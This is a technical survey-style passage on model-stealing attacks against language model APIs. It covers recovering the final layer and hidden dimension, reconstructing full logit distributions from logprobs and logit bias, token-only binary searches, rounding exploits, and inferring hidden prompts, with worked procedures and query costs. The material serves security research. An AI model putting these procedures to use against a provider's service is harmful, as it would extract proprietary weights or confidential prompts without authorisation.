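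In the toy model, every entry of W is a whole number. Rotating the row (1, 0) by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5), so an outsider who knew that the entries were whole numbers could reject that candidate. The outsider could not reject the 90-degree rotation, or any other rotation that only reorders the columns of W or flips their signs, but these rotations just relabel the hidden dimensions.

The hard part is finding the right rotation among infinitely many. This kind of problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and a family of public-key cryptosystems relies on similar problems being hard. The problem might be easier for the matrices in actual language models, but the researchers left that question to future work.

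### Going one layer deeper

An outsider who knows W up to a rotation can also calculate the hidden vector for any prompt, up to the same rotation. The 2024 researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer that produced those vectors, because the earlier layers are not linear.

Khilar, an independent researcher, argues that the obstacle is a lack of information in the outputs rather than a missing technique. The evidence comes from a toy network of width 64 whose inputs vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. A sublayer multiplies each input by a 32-by-64 matrix, applies a nonlinear function (tanh) to each of the 32 values, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original input. Normalisation and the final layer follow.

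The first matrix has 2,048 parameters. Each of its 32 rows acts on all 64 directions, but the inputs never enter 56 of them. So 32 × 56 = 1,792 parameters, or 87.5%, can change freely. When Khilar made large changes of this kind, the logits differed only by rounding error. Outputs also don't determine the sublayer's width. Khilar increased it from 32 to 34 without affecting any output by adding two units with the same input weights and opposite output weights, which cancel exactly.

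The result comes from a small artificial model, and Khilar leaves open a theorem about realistic architectures. The 87.5% figure follows from the choice to use only 8 of 64 input directions, which leaves 56 unused. If the inputs had used all 64, this source of freedom would have vanished. Even the smallest GPT-2 leaves only 11 of 768 directions almost unused at its last layer. If the inputs to one of its sublayers were similar, only about 1.4% of the input matrix would be free in this way. The toy network therefore shows that hidden freedom can exist below the last layer, but it is weak evidence of how much a commercial model has.

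The same network also shows that outputs can contain some information about deeper layers. Singular value decomposition gives a rank of 40, which is the 8 input directions plus the 32 that the sublayer can add, but only 8 numbers determine each hidden vector. Similarly, one number fixes a point's position on a circle, even though the circle spans two dimensions. Khilar estimated 7 to 8 dimensions by examining small neighbourhoods of the recovered hidden vectors, where a curved surface is nearly flat. The gap between 40 and 8 is a sign of a narrow, non-linear stage beneath the last layer.

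An outsider who can choose a network's inputs freely can recover more of it. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. An attention head weights each token using a softmax over scores and returns a weighted average. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of queries proportional to d² is enough to recover all the parameters of a single head with one numerical output.

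The method begins with inputs that contain a single vector. The softmax gives that vector a weight of 1, so the output is a linear function of it, and the attacker can recover the coefficients with d such queries. With two vectors, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which the attacker can invert to turn each output into a linear equation in the remaining parameters.

Real transformers have many heads in each layer, and the heads' parameters are not always recoverable. If two heads use the same scoring matrix, for example, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads into one, drops any that cancel out, and shows how to recover everything else. The algorithm repeats one input vector different numbers of times. As the number of copies grows, each head's contribution shrinks along its own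 curve, which lets the algorithm separate the heads. With H heads and width d, it needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 65,529 for 4 heads and a width of 64. Under further conditions, the method extends to a complete one-layer transformer and produces a network that computes the same function.

These results don't contradict Khilar's, because an attacker who can submit any vector can test all 64 directions. But API users can only send tokens from a fixed list, and dozens of layers transform those tokens before the outputs appear. The exact recovery proofs also require exact outputs. Kim and Kim show that small errors in the outputs can cause much larger errors in the parameters, and that the ratio of parameter error to output error has no general limit for models with several heads.

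### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

A model's behaviour may be learnable even when its weights are impossible to determine. All the rotated versions of a network behave identically, so someone who only wants to reproduce the outputs doesn't need to know which version the company has.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for structure in whole sequences. They take a set of opening texts, called histories, and a set of continuations, called futures. They join every history to every future and record the model's centred logits for the next token. The logits for each history form one row of a matrix. If this matrix has low rank, the row for one history is a weighted sum of the rows for a few others.

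The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply this, because it applies to each list of logits separately, and a row of the new matrix contains a list for every future. The last layer doesn't relate the hidden vector after one future to the one after another, so the rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the texts.

The researchers measured up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested several open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The singular values fell gradually, without the sharp drop that reveals d, and the i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but when α is below 1/2, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

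For OLMo-7b, an open model, α was about 0.536, and most of the other trained models were also slightly above 1/2. An untrained version of OLMo-1b scored 0.374, so the structure comes from training. The researchers describe the exponent as essentially unchanged across matrix sizes, but they note in an appendix that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. Since 0.536 is so close to 1/2, it is uncertain whether the exponent stays above 1/2 for all possible texts.

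They also used the structure to generate text. They wrote a target prompt as a weighted sum of other histories, then continued it by querying OLMo-1b only on those histories and combining the logits with the same weights. This worked to some extent even when the other histories were randomly shuffled tokens. The continuations often reflected information from the target prompt, but many were unnatural. Finding the weights still required queries on the target prompt itself.

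They first prove that every model whose rank is exactly d across whole sequences is equivalent to a simple one, which keeps a vector of length d, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on each new token and its position, and feeds it to a final layer with a softmax. Learning such a model from its generated text alone is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. It becomes feasible when the learner can get logits for any text it chooses, with the number of queries and the computing time growing only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the desired accuracy.

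Real models have low rank only approximately. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extend the guarantee to this case in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. Their algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a list of test futures. It expresses the text so far as a weighted sum of the basis histories, then applies the same weights to their logits to predict the next token. It compares its predictions with the real model's on newly sampled futures. When the two differ on a future, the algorithm adds that future to the list and starts again. In a space of d dimensions, only about d futures at each position can add a new direction, so the process ends after a manageable number of rounds. A further step keeps the weights small so that errors don't multiply with every token.

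The result is a program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model. Like a distilled model, it copies the original's behaviour without recovering any of its weights, but it comes with a proof that the copy is close. The proof requires exact logprobs for the entire vocabulary after any text, and it requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, the researchers found that the error falls as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in rank only halves the error, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it.

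A simplified version of the algorithm did learn something from TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

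## Rebuilding the full distribution from log-probabilities and logit bias

In February 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely of about 100,000 tokens at each position. To find d or recover W, an outsider had to use logit bias to bring the other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then correct their logprobs for the bias.

Several people worked out versions of this in late 2023 and early 2024, for different reasons. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, wanted full distributions because they contain clues to a company's hidden prompts. Their main method used a binary search over bias values and needed no logprobs. For APIs that return the top two logprobs, they also gave a faster method that takes one call per token plus one call without bias. Co-author Justin Chiu was the main developer of *openlogprobs*, a Python package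 that automates the extraction, and Matthew Finlayson later contributed a faster algorithm to it. Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, needed the logprobs of particular unlikely tokens to search for prompts that make a model output a chosen string.

These methods worked on OpenAI's models until March 2024, when the company stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned.

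### Comparing every token with the favourite

The most accurate method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses one token as a fixed reference point. Let R be the token that the model ranks first when there is no bias. The attacker adds a large bias B to four other tokens, and the API returns those four together with R. Softmax subtracts the same constant, c, from every logit in that query, so the logprobs of R and of a boosted token i are

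y_R = z_R − c and y_i = z_i + B − c.

Subtracting one from the other removes c:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

Suppose a model has three tokens with logits 5, 2 and −1, and the attacker adds B = 10 to the third. The logits become 5, 2 and 9. The API reports a logprob of about −4.019 for the first token, which is R, and −0.019 for the third. The formula gives −4.019 + 0.019 + 10 = 6, which is the true gap between 5 and −1. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts B instead of adding it, which would give −14.)

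The constant c depends on which tokens the attacker has boosted, so it changes with every query. R therefore has to appear in every response to put all the results on the same scale. This leaves four of the five places for new tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same method and used it to calculate actual probabilities. They first send one query with no bias to get R's ordinary logprob. In the example this is −0.051, so the third token's ordinary logprob is 6 lower, or −6.051, and its probability is 0.236%.

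The bias has to be large enough to lift even the least likely token into the top five. OpenAI's maximum of 100 was normally enough, because every token's logit was within 100 of the highest for most models and the prompts the researchers used. A bias much larger than necessary does little harm. At B = 30, the API in the example would report −24 for R and 0 for the third token, and the formula would still give 6.

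As with any method based on logprobs, one constant stays unknown, so the attacker sets z_R to 0. In exact arithmetic, no choice of biases could reveal the constant, but real hardware rounds its results, and the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) showed that an attacker can choose biases that exploit this rounding to recover the constant, provided that the logits don't change between queries and the attacker knows roughly what range they lie in.

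### Using all five places

Both of the March 2024 groups also found a way to use all five places in each query for new tokens, rather than giving one to a token whose logit is already known. In theory, this reduces the number of queries from 25,000 to 20,000.

The attacker boosts five tokens by B and reads their biased probabilities, p′. Let s be the sum of these five probabilities, so that the rest of the vocabulary has a total of 1 − s. Removing the bias would divide the weight of each boosted token by e^B and leave every other weight alone. The weights would then be e^(−B)p′_i for each boosted token and 1 − s for everything else. Rescaling them so that they add up to 1 gives the original probability:

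p_i = p′_i / (e^B(1 − s) + s).

This formula needs no reference token because all probabilities add up to 1, which sets the scale. It therefore also works with an API that returns only one logprob, at one token per query. In the three-token example, boosting the third token by 10 raises its probability to 98.11%, so 1 − s is 1.89%. Since e^10 is about 22,026, the formula gives p = 0.236%, as before.

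The term e^B(1 − s) becomes inaccurate when the bias is large, because s is then so close to 1 that rounding distorts or erases the difference, an error known as catastrophic cancellation. At B = 20, the true value of 1 − s in the example is about 0.0000009. A 32-bit number just below 1 can be off by about 0.00000003, so the answer can be wrong by about 3%. At B = 30, s for the third token rounds to exactly 1, and the formula returns p = 100% for a token whose real probability is 0.236%.

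A small bias avoids the rounding but may not bring the token into the top five. Each token therefore has its own range of suitable biases, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes Chiu's solution, which was to start with a low bias across the whole vocabulary and repeatedly raise it for the tokens that hadn't yet appeared, until all of them had.

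Hayase and colleagues guessed a suitable bias on the first try more than 99% of the time and used a binary search for the rest. Their search changed one token at a time, so the score of the previous version was a good estimate of the new token's probability. They set B to minus the logarithm of this estimate. If the estimate is right, the bias raises an unlikely token's probability to about 50%, which is high enough to put it in the top five and far enough from 1 that rounding does no damage. For the token with a probability of 0.236%, B would be 6.05.

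The same algebra works when the attacker can't freely choose the biases or the returned tokens. Each logprob gives one linear equation in the exponentials of the logits. With v tokens, v − 1 independent equations determine all the logits up to the usual additive constant. Additional logprobs make the result more precise, because the attacker can find the logits that best fit all the equations.

Someone who needs only the probabilities of the more likely tokens can use the bias in the opposite direction. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* describes how to push down the tokens whose probabilities are already known, so that the next most likely ones take their places. If the penalty is strong enough, a new token's true probability is its reported probability multiplied by one minus the known tokens' total probability. In the three-token example, the first token has a probability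 of 95.03%, which leaves 4.97% for the other two. Suppressing it raises the second token's reported probability to 95.26%, so the second token's true probability is 95.26% of 4.97%, or 4.73%.

This is efficient because a few tokens usually account for most of the probability. Morris and colleagues found that the top 1,000 accounted for 98% of it on average. But OpenAI accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per request, so suppressing known tokens could reveal only about the 305 most likely tokens. The resulting lists also cover different tokens for each prompt, so they are of little use for finding d.

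### A bias of minus one

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also includes an attack on a hypothetical API that the researchers considered stricter than any real one. The API returns only the logprob of the most likely token and allows only biases of 0 and −1, so users can't raise an unlikely token to the top.

But lowering a token's logit by 1 still has a small effect on the top token. It cuts the lowered token's weight to 1/e of its former value, or 36.8%. The total weight shrinks, so the top token's share of it rises slightly, and the size of the rise reveals how much weight the lowered token had. If y_top is the top token's logprob without the bias and y′_top is its logprob with it, the lowered token's probability is

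p = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

If a token has a probability of 0.01, the bias removes 63.2% of its weight, so the total weight falls from 1 to 0.99368 and the top token's logprob rises by 0.00634. The reverse calculation recovers the token's probability from that rise, since exp(−0.00634) − 1 = −0.00632 and −0.00632 / −0.632 = 0.01.

The attacker learns the token's probability without seeing the token in an answer, but the change in the top logprob shrinks in proportion to that probability. If p is one in a billion, the top logprob rises by only 0.0000000006. That is about a hundredth of the smallest change possible in a 32-bit number just below 1, so the API returns the same logprob as before. This is a serious weakness because most tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary are very unlikely at any given position.

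### Measured precision and cost

The researchers compared the logits each method recovered with the true logits. They measured precision in bits of agreement, where each extra bit halves the error.

| Method | Logprobs the API shows | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five new tokens per query | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
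| Bias of −1 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

Learning five tokens at a time should have taken 0.2 queries per logit, but in practice it took more than three times as many because the attacker often had to adjust the bias and query again. It was also much less accurate, with an error of about one part in 2,900, compared with one part in 8 million for the reference-token method. Finlayson and colleagues report the same severe instability and also give up one place in each query to avoid it.

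An accuracy of 23.0 bits is close to the limit of a 32-bit number, which holds 24 significant bits. Whether such accuracy is useful depends on how the provider computes its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format used by several commercial models by searching for a constant that would turn the logprobs back into numbers that format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use the 16-bit format BF16. A BF16 number has only 8 significant bits, so even a perfect extraction method would return coarsely rounded logits from these newer models.

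### Several distributions from one query

Providers limit how many queries a customer can send per minute, so the number of queries determines how long an attack takes. Its cost depends on the number of tokens, because providers charge by the token.

With the reference-token method, the shortest query uses two tokens, one sent and one received, and reveals four logits, or half a token per logit. gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every query, bringing the total to nine tokens for four logits, or 2.25 tokens per logit.

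A longer query would spread the overhead over more results. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for every position in the prompt, but the company removed that option, so the API returns them only for tokens the model generates. The attacker therefore has to make the model generate a known text to get useful logprobs at several positions from one query.

The researchers did this by forcing the model to repeat itself. They gave one token, x, a large bias B, and gave four others a smaller bias B′. If the gap between the two biases is big enough, the model always chooses x, so it writes x over and over. If B′ is also big enough, the other four tokens are always in the top five. The first position then gives logprobs for the original prompt, the second for the prompt followed by x, the third for the prompt followed by x twice, and so on. At each position, x serves as the reference token:

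z_x − z_i = y_x − y_i + B′ − B.

If the model generates m tokens per query, each query reveals 4m logits. With m = 50, 25,000 queries produce 50 full lists, each for a different prompt, instead of one. Including gpt-3.5-turbo's overhead, each query uses 58 tokens and reveals 200 logits, which reduces the tokens used per logit from 2.25 to 0.29.

The repetition works because OpenAI's API applied one set of biases to the whole generated text, and an attacker who only wants varied prompts can use any text. But Hayase and colleagues needed the probability of a particular string of different tokens. A bias that suited one position could fail at the next, so they had to score the string one token at a time, adding the earlier tokens to the prompt for each new query.

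### When the same query gets different answers

The formulas so far assume that the model's logits stay the same while the attacker collects them, but on real APIs they often change. Hayase and colleagues sent the same 20-token prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct 1,000 times and measured the total logprob of a fixed 8-token continuation. Its standard deviation was 0.068, even though their own calculation was accurate to at least three decimal places. If the variation at the eight positions was independent, this comes to about 0.024 per token, far more than the error of the reference-token method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that logprobs from APIs are usually non-deterministic.

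For an attacker, the worst consequence is a list that mixes logits from different outputs. Suppose the provider runs two copies of a model whose small arithmetic differences produce slightly different hidden vectors for the same prompt. The full output of either copy is still W times a hidden vector, so it lies in the model's image, but a list that takes some logits from each copy generally doesn't. Each such list can make the measured dimension too large.

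Finlayson and colleagues found a way to tell which copy of the model answered a request. They assume that the API returns one of n fixed outputs at random, perhaps because it sends requests to different machines. The attacker leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased and boosts three others. This shifts the logprobs of the top two by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same and identifies the copy. If one copy gives the top two tokens logits of 5 and 2, and another gives them 5.01 and 2, the gap is always 3 for the first copy and 3.01 for the second.

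The attacker repeats each query until the desired copy answers, which takes n tries on average if all copies are equally likely. With three new tokens per query, a full output takes about nv/3 calls. For four copies and 100,000 tokens, this is about 133,000 calls, more than five times as many as on an API that always gives the same answer.

This correction works only if the API has a small number of fixed outputs. If the noise varied continuously, two answers would rarely have exactly the same gap, and the attacker couldn't sort them. Finlayson and colleagues used the correction on gpt-3.5-turbo, and any noise it missed could have raised their estimate of the model's hidden dimension.

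### From a few thousand logprobs to the full list

All of these methods work through the entire vocabulary for each new prompt. Once the attacker knows the model's image, the softmax bottleneck makes most of that work unnecessary. Every new output is a weighted sum of d known outputs, and about d probabilities are enough to find the d weights.

In the toy model with d = 2 and v = 4, suppose the attacker has the full outputs for prompts 1 and 2 but has measured only tokens 1, 2 and 3 for prompt 3. Their logprobs are −3.07, −6.07 and −4.07. The attacker subtracts token 1's logprob from the other two to remove the unknown constant.

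| Token | Prompt 1, relative to token 1 | Prompt 2, relative to token 1 | Prompt 3, relative to token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | ? |

The first two rows give two equations for the weights a and b:

a − 2b = −3 and 2a + b = −1.

The solution is a = −1 and b = 1. Applying these weights to the last row gives 1 + 2 = 3, so token 4's logprob is −3.07 + 3 = −0.07. This is the correct probability, about 93%, and the attacker found it without querying token 4 under prompt 3.

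For a real model, the procedure is:

1. Collect d linearly independent full outputs, using any of the methods for combining logprobs with logit bias.
2. For a new prompt, measure the logprobs of d + 1 tokens. One of them serves as the reference, which leaves d differences.
3. Solve the resulting d equations for the d weights.
4. Apply the weights to the d full outputs to calculate the logprobs of all the other tokens.

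Finlayson and colleagues estimated the costs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096, and an API that returns five logprobs. The last column shows the price of getting the 4,096 full outputs that determine the model's image.

| Method | Calls per full output | Price of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Five new tokens per query | 20,000 | $410 |
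| Reference token | 25,000 | $512 |
| Correction for four copies of the model | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Shortcut, once the image is known | about 800 | – |

The estimate of 800 calls assumes five new tokens per call. The more reliable reference-token method gives four, so it would need about 1,000 calls. This is roughly 24 times fewer than 25,000 calls, because the vocabulary is about 24 times as large as the hidden dimension.

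Before using the shortcut, an attacker has to recover the image by collecting the 4,096 full outputs, which takes about 102 million calls at 25,000 calls each. The shortcut therefore saves calls only for someone who needs many more outputs afterwards, such as a researcher who wants to train a copy of the model on its full distributions. But only one person has to collect the image, because anyone else can reuse it for as long as the provider keeps the same final layer. The shortcut also reduces the number of tokens to search for on an API that returns no logprobs.

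In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to recover hidden prompts. Because d + 1 logprobs normally contain all the information in the hidden vector, they gave these numbers directly to a second model, which they had trained to guess the prompt. They didn't need to calculate the missing logprobs or even know the image.

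Nazir and colleagues got better results from d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first d in the vocabulary. They thought this was probably because some of the first d tokens have rows in W that are almost weighted sums of the others, so their logprobs add little new information. The same problem would affect an attacker reconstructing the full list, because nearly redundant equations turn small measurement errors into large errors in the weights. The extra tokens cost little. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that they needed about 4,600 logprobs per position, compared with 100,277 for the full vocabulary, so they could cover 21 positions of generated text for less than the price of one complete list.

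## Recovering logits when the API returns only the chosen token

Since March 2024, Google and OpenAI have limited how users can combine logit bias with logprobs. The strictest such limit is token-only access, where the API accepts biases but returns only the chosen token. A single token contains much less information than five logprobs, but at temperature 0 it still shows which token has the highest logit after the biases are added. An attacker can therefore choose which logits to compare by setting the biases.

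### The smallest bias that wins

In the model with three tokens, A, B and C have logits of 5, 2 and −1. With no bias, the API returns A. Adding a bias to C changes the output to C only if the bias is more than 6. The bias at which the output switches is therefore the gap between the logits of A and C. Morris and colleagues find it by binary search, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes the same method in an appendix. The attacker starts with a range that must contain the gap, tries the bias in the middle, and uses the returned token to decide which half to keep.

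Suppose the attacker knows only that C's gap is between 0 and 100, and wants to find it to within 0.1.

| Query | Bias on C | Token returned | Gap must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | C | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | C | 0 and 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | C | 0 and 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | C | 0 and 6.25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | A | 3.125 and 6.25 |
| 6 | 4.688 | A | 4.688 and 6.25 |
| 7 | 5.469 | A | 5.469 and 6.25 |
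| 8 | 5.859 | A | 5.859 and 6.25 |
| 9 | 6.055 | C | 5.859 and 6.055 |
| 10 | 5.957 | A | 5.957 and 6.055 |

The last range is 0.098 wide, and its midpoint, 6.006, is close to the true gap of 6. The search takes log₂(range / tolerance) queries, rounded up. Here that is log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97, or 10 queries.

At this tolerance, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about a million queries, 40 times as many as the reference-token method needs when the API returns five logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a much smaller tolerance, one millionth, would take 800,000 calls per full output and cost $16,384 for the 4,096 outputs that determine the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. But these figures use a base-10 logarithm, and repeated halving requires base 2. The corrected figures are about 2.7 million calls per output and, at the same prices, about $54,000 for the image.

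The version by Morris and colleagues starts with a small bias, doubles it until the API returns the token, then searches below that value, so it doesn't need to know the largest possible gap. They tested it on a copy of Llama 2 they ran behind a simulated API. It recovered useful logits in fewer queries than sampling randomly and counting how often each token appeared. Very unlikely tokens almost never appear in samples, but a large enough bias makes the API return them.

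However, this method can't recover every token's logit. If the API caps biases at 100, raising a token's bias can't make the model choose it when its logit is more than 100 below the highest. Lowering the top tokens' logits at the same time raises this limit to as much as 200.

Some APIs accept biases and also return the top token's ordinary logprob. Nazir and colleagues described OpenAI's API in these terms in June 2025. Binary search then gives actual probabilities, because the top token's logprob minus another token's gap is that token's own logprob. (The formula in their paper adds the gap instead of subtracting it.)

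### Hundreds of inequalities from one answer

Binary search on one token yields at most one bit of information per query, because each answer is a yes or a no. Biasing many tokens at once yields more, because the API's response shows which of them scored highest.

If token k wins, its biased logit is at least as high as every other token's:

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j for every other token j.

Suppose the attacker adds 50 to the logits of both B and C. The totals are 5 for A, 52 for B and 49 for C, so the API returns B. This shows that B's original logit is at most 50 below A's and at least as high as C's. If the attacker instead adds 25 to B and 50 to C, the totals are 5, 27 and 49, and the API returns C. C's original logit is therefore at most 50 below A's and at most 25 below B's. With biases on 300 tokens, each answer gives about 300 such inequalities.

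The attacker can also combine inequalities. If B is at most 4 below A, and C is at most 3 below B, then C is at most 7 below A, even if the attacker has never compared C with A. Finding the tightest bound from thousands of inequalities is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a map. Each token is a place, and each inequality is a one-way road whose length is the number in the inequality. A standard algorithm solves this in time proportional to the cube of the number of tokens. For 300 tokens, it takes no longer than the API takes to send its next reply.

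After each answer, the attacker updates the possible range for every token and chooses new biases. The obvious choice is to assume that each logit is in the middle of its range and add the bias that would bring it level with A. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that this method needs 5.4 queries per logit, compared with 10.0 for binary search, and is far more precise.

But the middle is a poor choice, because some tokens then win much more often than others. Token A wins only if all 300 other tokens are in the lower half of their ranges. If each logit is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance is 1 in 2³⁰⁰. Tokens with narrow ranges also rarely beat tokens with wide ones. The attacker therefore keeps getting the same kind of inequality and learns little from it.

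The researchers' best method uses smaller biases to even out the chances. With N tokens besides A, it assumes that each logit is a fraction c of the way up its range, where

c = (N + 1)^(−1/N).

For N = 300, c is 0.981, so a token overtakes A only if its logit is in the top 1.9% of its range. The chance that none of the 300 does so is 0.981³⁰⁰, or 1 in 301, which makes A as likely to be returned as any other token. If every range initially runs from 100 below A's logit up to A's logit, the first query adds only 1.9 to each of the other tokens' logits instead of 50. This change reduces the number of queries per logit to 3.7 and raises the precision from 15.7 to 18.0 bits.

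### A lower limit on the number of queries

No method can get more information from an answer than the answer contains, and this gives a minimum number of queries. If a logit can be anywhere in a range of 100 and the attacker wants it to within ε, there are 100/ε values to choose from, which amounts to log₂(100/ε) bits. An API that accepts biases for 300 tokens lets the attacker choose among about 300 possible answers, so each answer provides at most log₂(300) = 8.23 bits. The number of queries per logit is therefore at least

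log₂(100/ε) / log₂(300) ≈ 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε).

For 18 bits of precision, ε is 2⁻¹⁸, and the minimum is 3.0 queries per logit.

| Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Minimum at that precision | Queries for 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, middle of range | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced | 18.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 370,000 |

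The balanced method uses only about 24% more queries than the minimum, so little improvement is possible under these assumptions. The main one is that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the whole range. Real logits tend to cluster, so each contains less information than the formula assumes, and an attacker who knew the typical distribution could in principle use fewer queries. Krystof Mitka's bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), presents another algorithm, which uses only biases, and analyses its limits.

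The softmax bottleneck also makes logits dependent on one another, and the shortcuts based on it still work with token-only access. For a model with d = 4,096 whose image is already known, recovering a new full output takes about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000. Finding only the hidden dimension takes roughly 60 million queries, compared with about 4 million when the API returns five logprobs.

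These figures are for an API that always gives consistent answers. The researchers' code, described in Ecosyste.ms' *Supplementary code for Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), runs the token-only attacks on a known list of logits, not on an API. On a real service, small variations in the logits can change which token wins a close comparison. A wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half of the range. In the methods with many tokens, it adds a false inequality that can distort the bounds on other tokens. Finlayson and colleagues could tell different copies of gpt-3.5-turbo apart by the gap between the top two logprobs, but token-only access hides that gap.

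### How rounding exposes the shared constant

In exact arithmetic, these comparisons can't reveal the constant that all the logits share, because adding 7 to every logit raises both sides of every comparison by 7. But Chen and Gong's rounding method recovers the constant from chosen tokens alone.

In their example, two tokens have logits of either (30, 28) or (29.875, 27.875). Both logits in the second pair are 0.125 lower, so the two pairs give exactly the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3/2²¹ (about 4.0000014) to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 3/2²¹ in both cases.

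A 32-bit floating-point number can't always represent such a small excess. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers is about 0.0000019 for values from 16 to 32, and about 0.0000038 for values from 32 to 64.

| Logits | First token's total | Second token's exact total | Second token's total after rounding | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 28) | 32 | 32.0000014 | 32 | First, if it wins ties |
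| (29.875, 27.875) | 31.875 | 31.8750014 | 31.8750019 | Second |

Just above 32, the excess is less than half the spacing, so it rounds down to zero and the tokens tie. Just below 32, it is more than half the spacing, so it rounds up and the second token is chosen. One query therefore distinguishes two pairs of logits that even a full list of ordinary probabilities could not. This particular query works only if the software breaks ties by choosing the first token. If it chose the second, the result would be the same in both cases.

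To find the actual logits, Chen and Gong turn this into a search:

1. Send a query with no bias to find the top token, A. Then suppress A to find another token, B.
2. Raise B's bias by binary search to find the gap between the two logits. This takes at most 23 queries and leaves two possible values, depending on which token wins a tie.
3. Send three queries near a power of two, such as 32, to find out which token wins ties. This also settles the gap.
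4. Guess a value for A's logit, and choose biases that would bring both tokens exactly to the power of two if the guess were right. Then add one tiny step to the token that loses ties. If A's logit is lower than the guess, both totals are below the power of two, the step survives rounding, and that token wins. If A's logit is equal to the guess or higher, the coarser spacing makes the answers follow a repeating pattern of four.
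5. Use up to three queries to find A's position in the pattern, then try only every fourth guess. For these guesses, the answer simply reveals whether the guess is too high, so a binary search of at most 21 queries finds A's logit exactly.

This takes at most 50 queries, plus two to choose the tokens. The separate procedure for negative logits takes at most 47, plus two. Chen and Gong prove that any procedure that recovers both logits and the tie-breaking rule from such two-way answers needs at least 46 queries in the worst case. If the provider stores logits in the 16-bit format BF16 and adds biases in 32-bit arithmetic, there are far fewer values to search, and an attacker who knows this needs at most 15 queries after choosing the tokens.

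Once the attacker knows A's logit, subtracting the gaps that ordinary binary search provides gives every other logit too.

### Why the range matters

The bound of 52 queries holds only if the attacker knows roughly where the logits lie. A bias of at most 100 must be able to move both tokens' logits across the chosen power of two, and the search can return a wrong answer if the logits are outside the assumed range.

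Chen and Gong tested this on 11 open models with between 14 million and 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each. For each model, they chose a range based on the logits from eight other prompts. The search succeeded on all 504 prompts whose logits were inside that range. On the other 200, it returned a wrong answer for 103 and no answer for 97.

They reduced these errors by trying several ranges, checking each candidate with further queries, and moving on to another pair of tokens if the checks failed. When they ran this version on saved logits from the same prompts, it recovered 632 of the 704 and returned no wrong answers. The other 72 needed biases larger than 100, and raising the limit to 256 for one model and 160 for another recovered all of them. A provider's cap on biases therefore offers some protection, but only for models whose logits are far from any usable power of two.

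The strongest test used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters, on the open-source serving systems vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The researchers searched two ranges, around 16 and 32, and recovered the logits for all 128 prompts on each system. They had used half of these prompts to develop the procedure, and the other half were new. Each recovery took 118.5 calls on average, including failed attempts and checks. But they had narrowed the search to two ranges using earlier work with the same model. When they searched 34 ranges on another small model, GPT-Neo-125M, they again recovered the logits for every prompt, but the average rose to 2,428 calls.

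### Extracting a complete output layer

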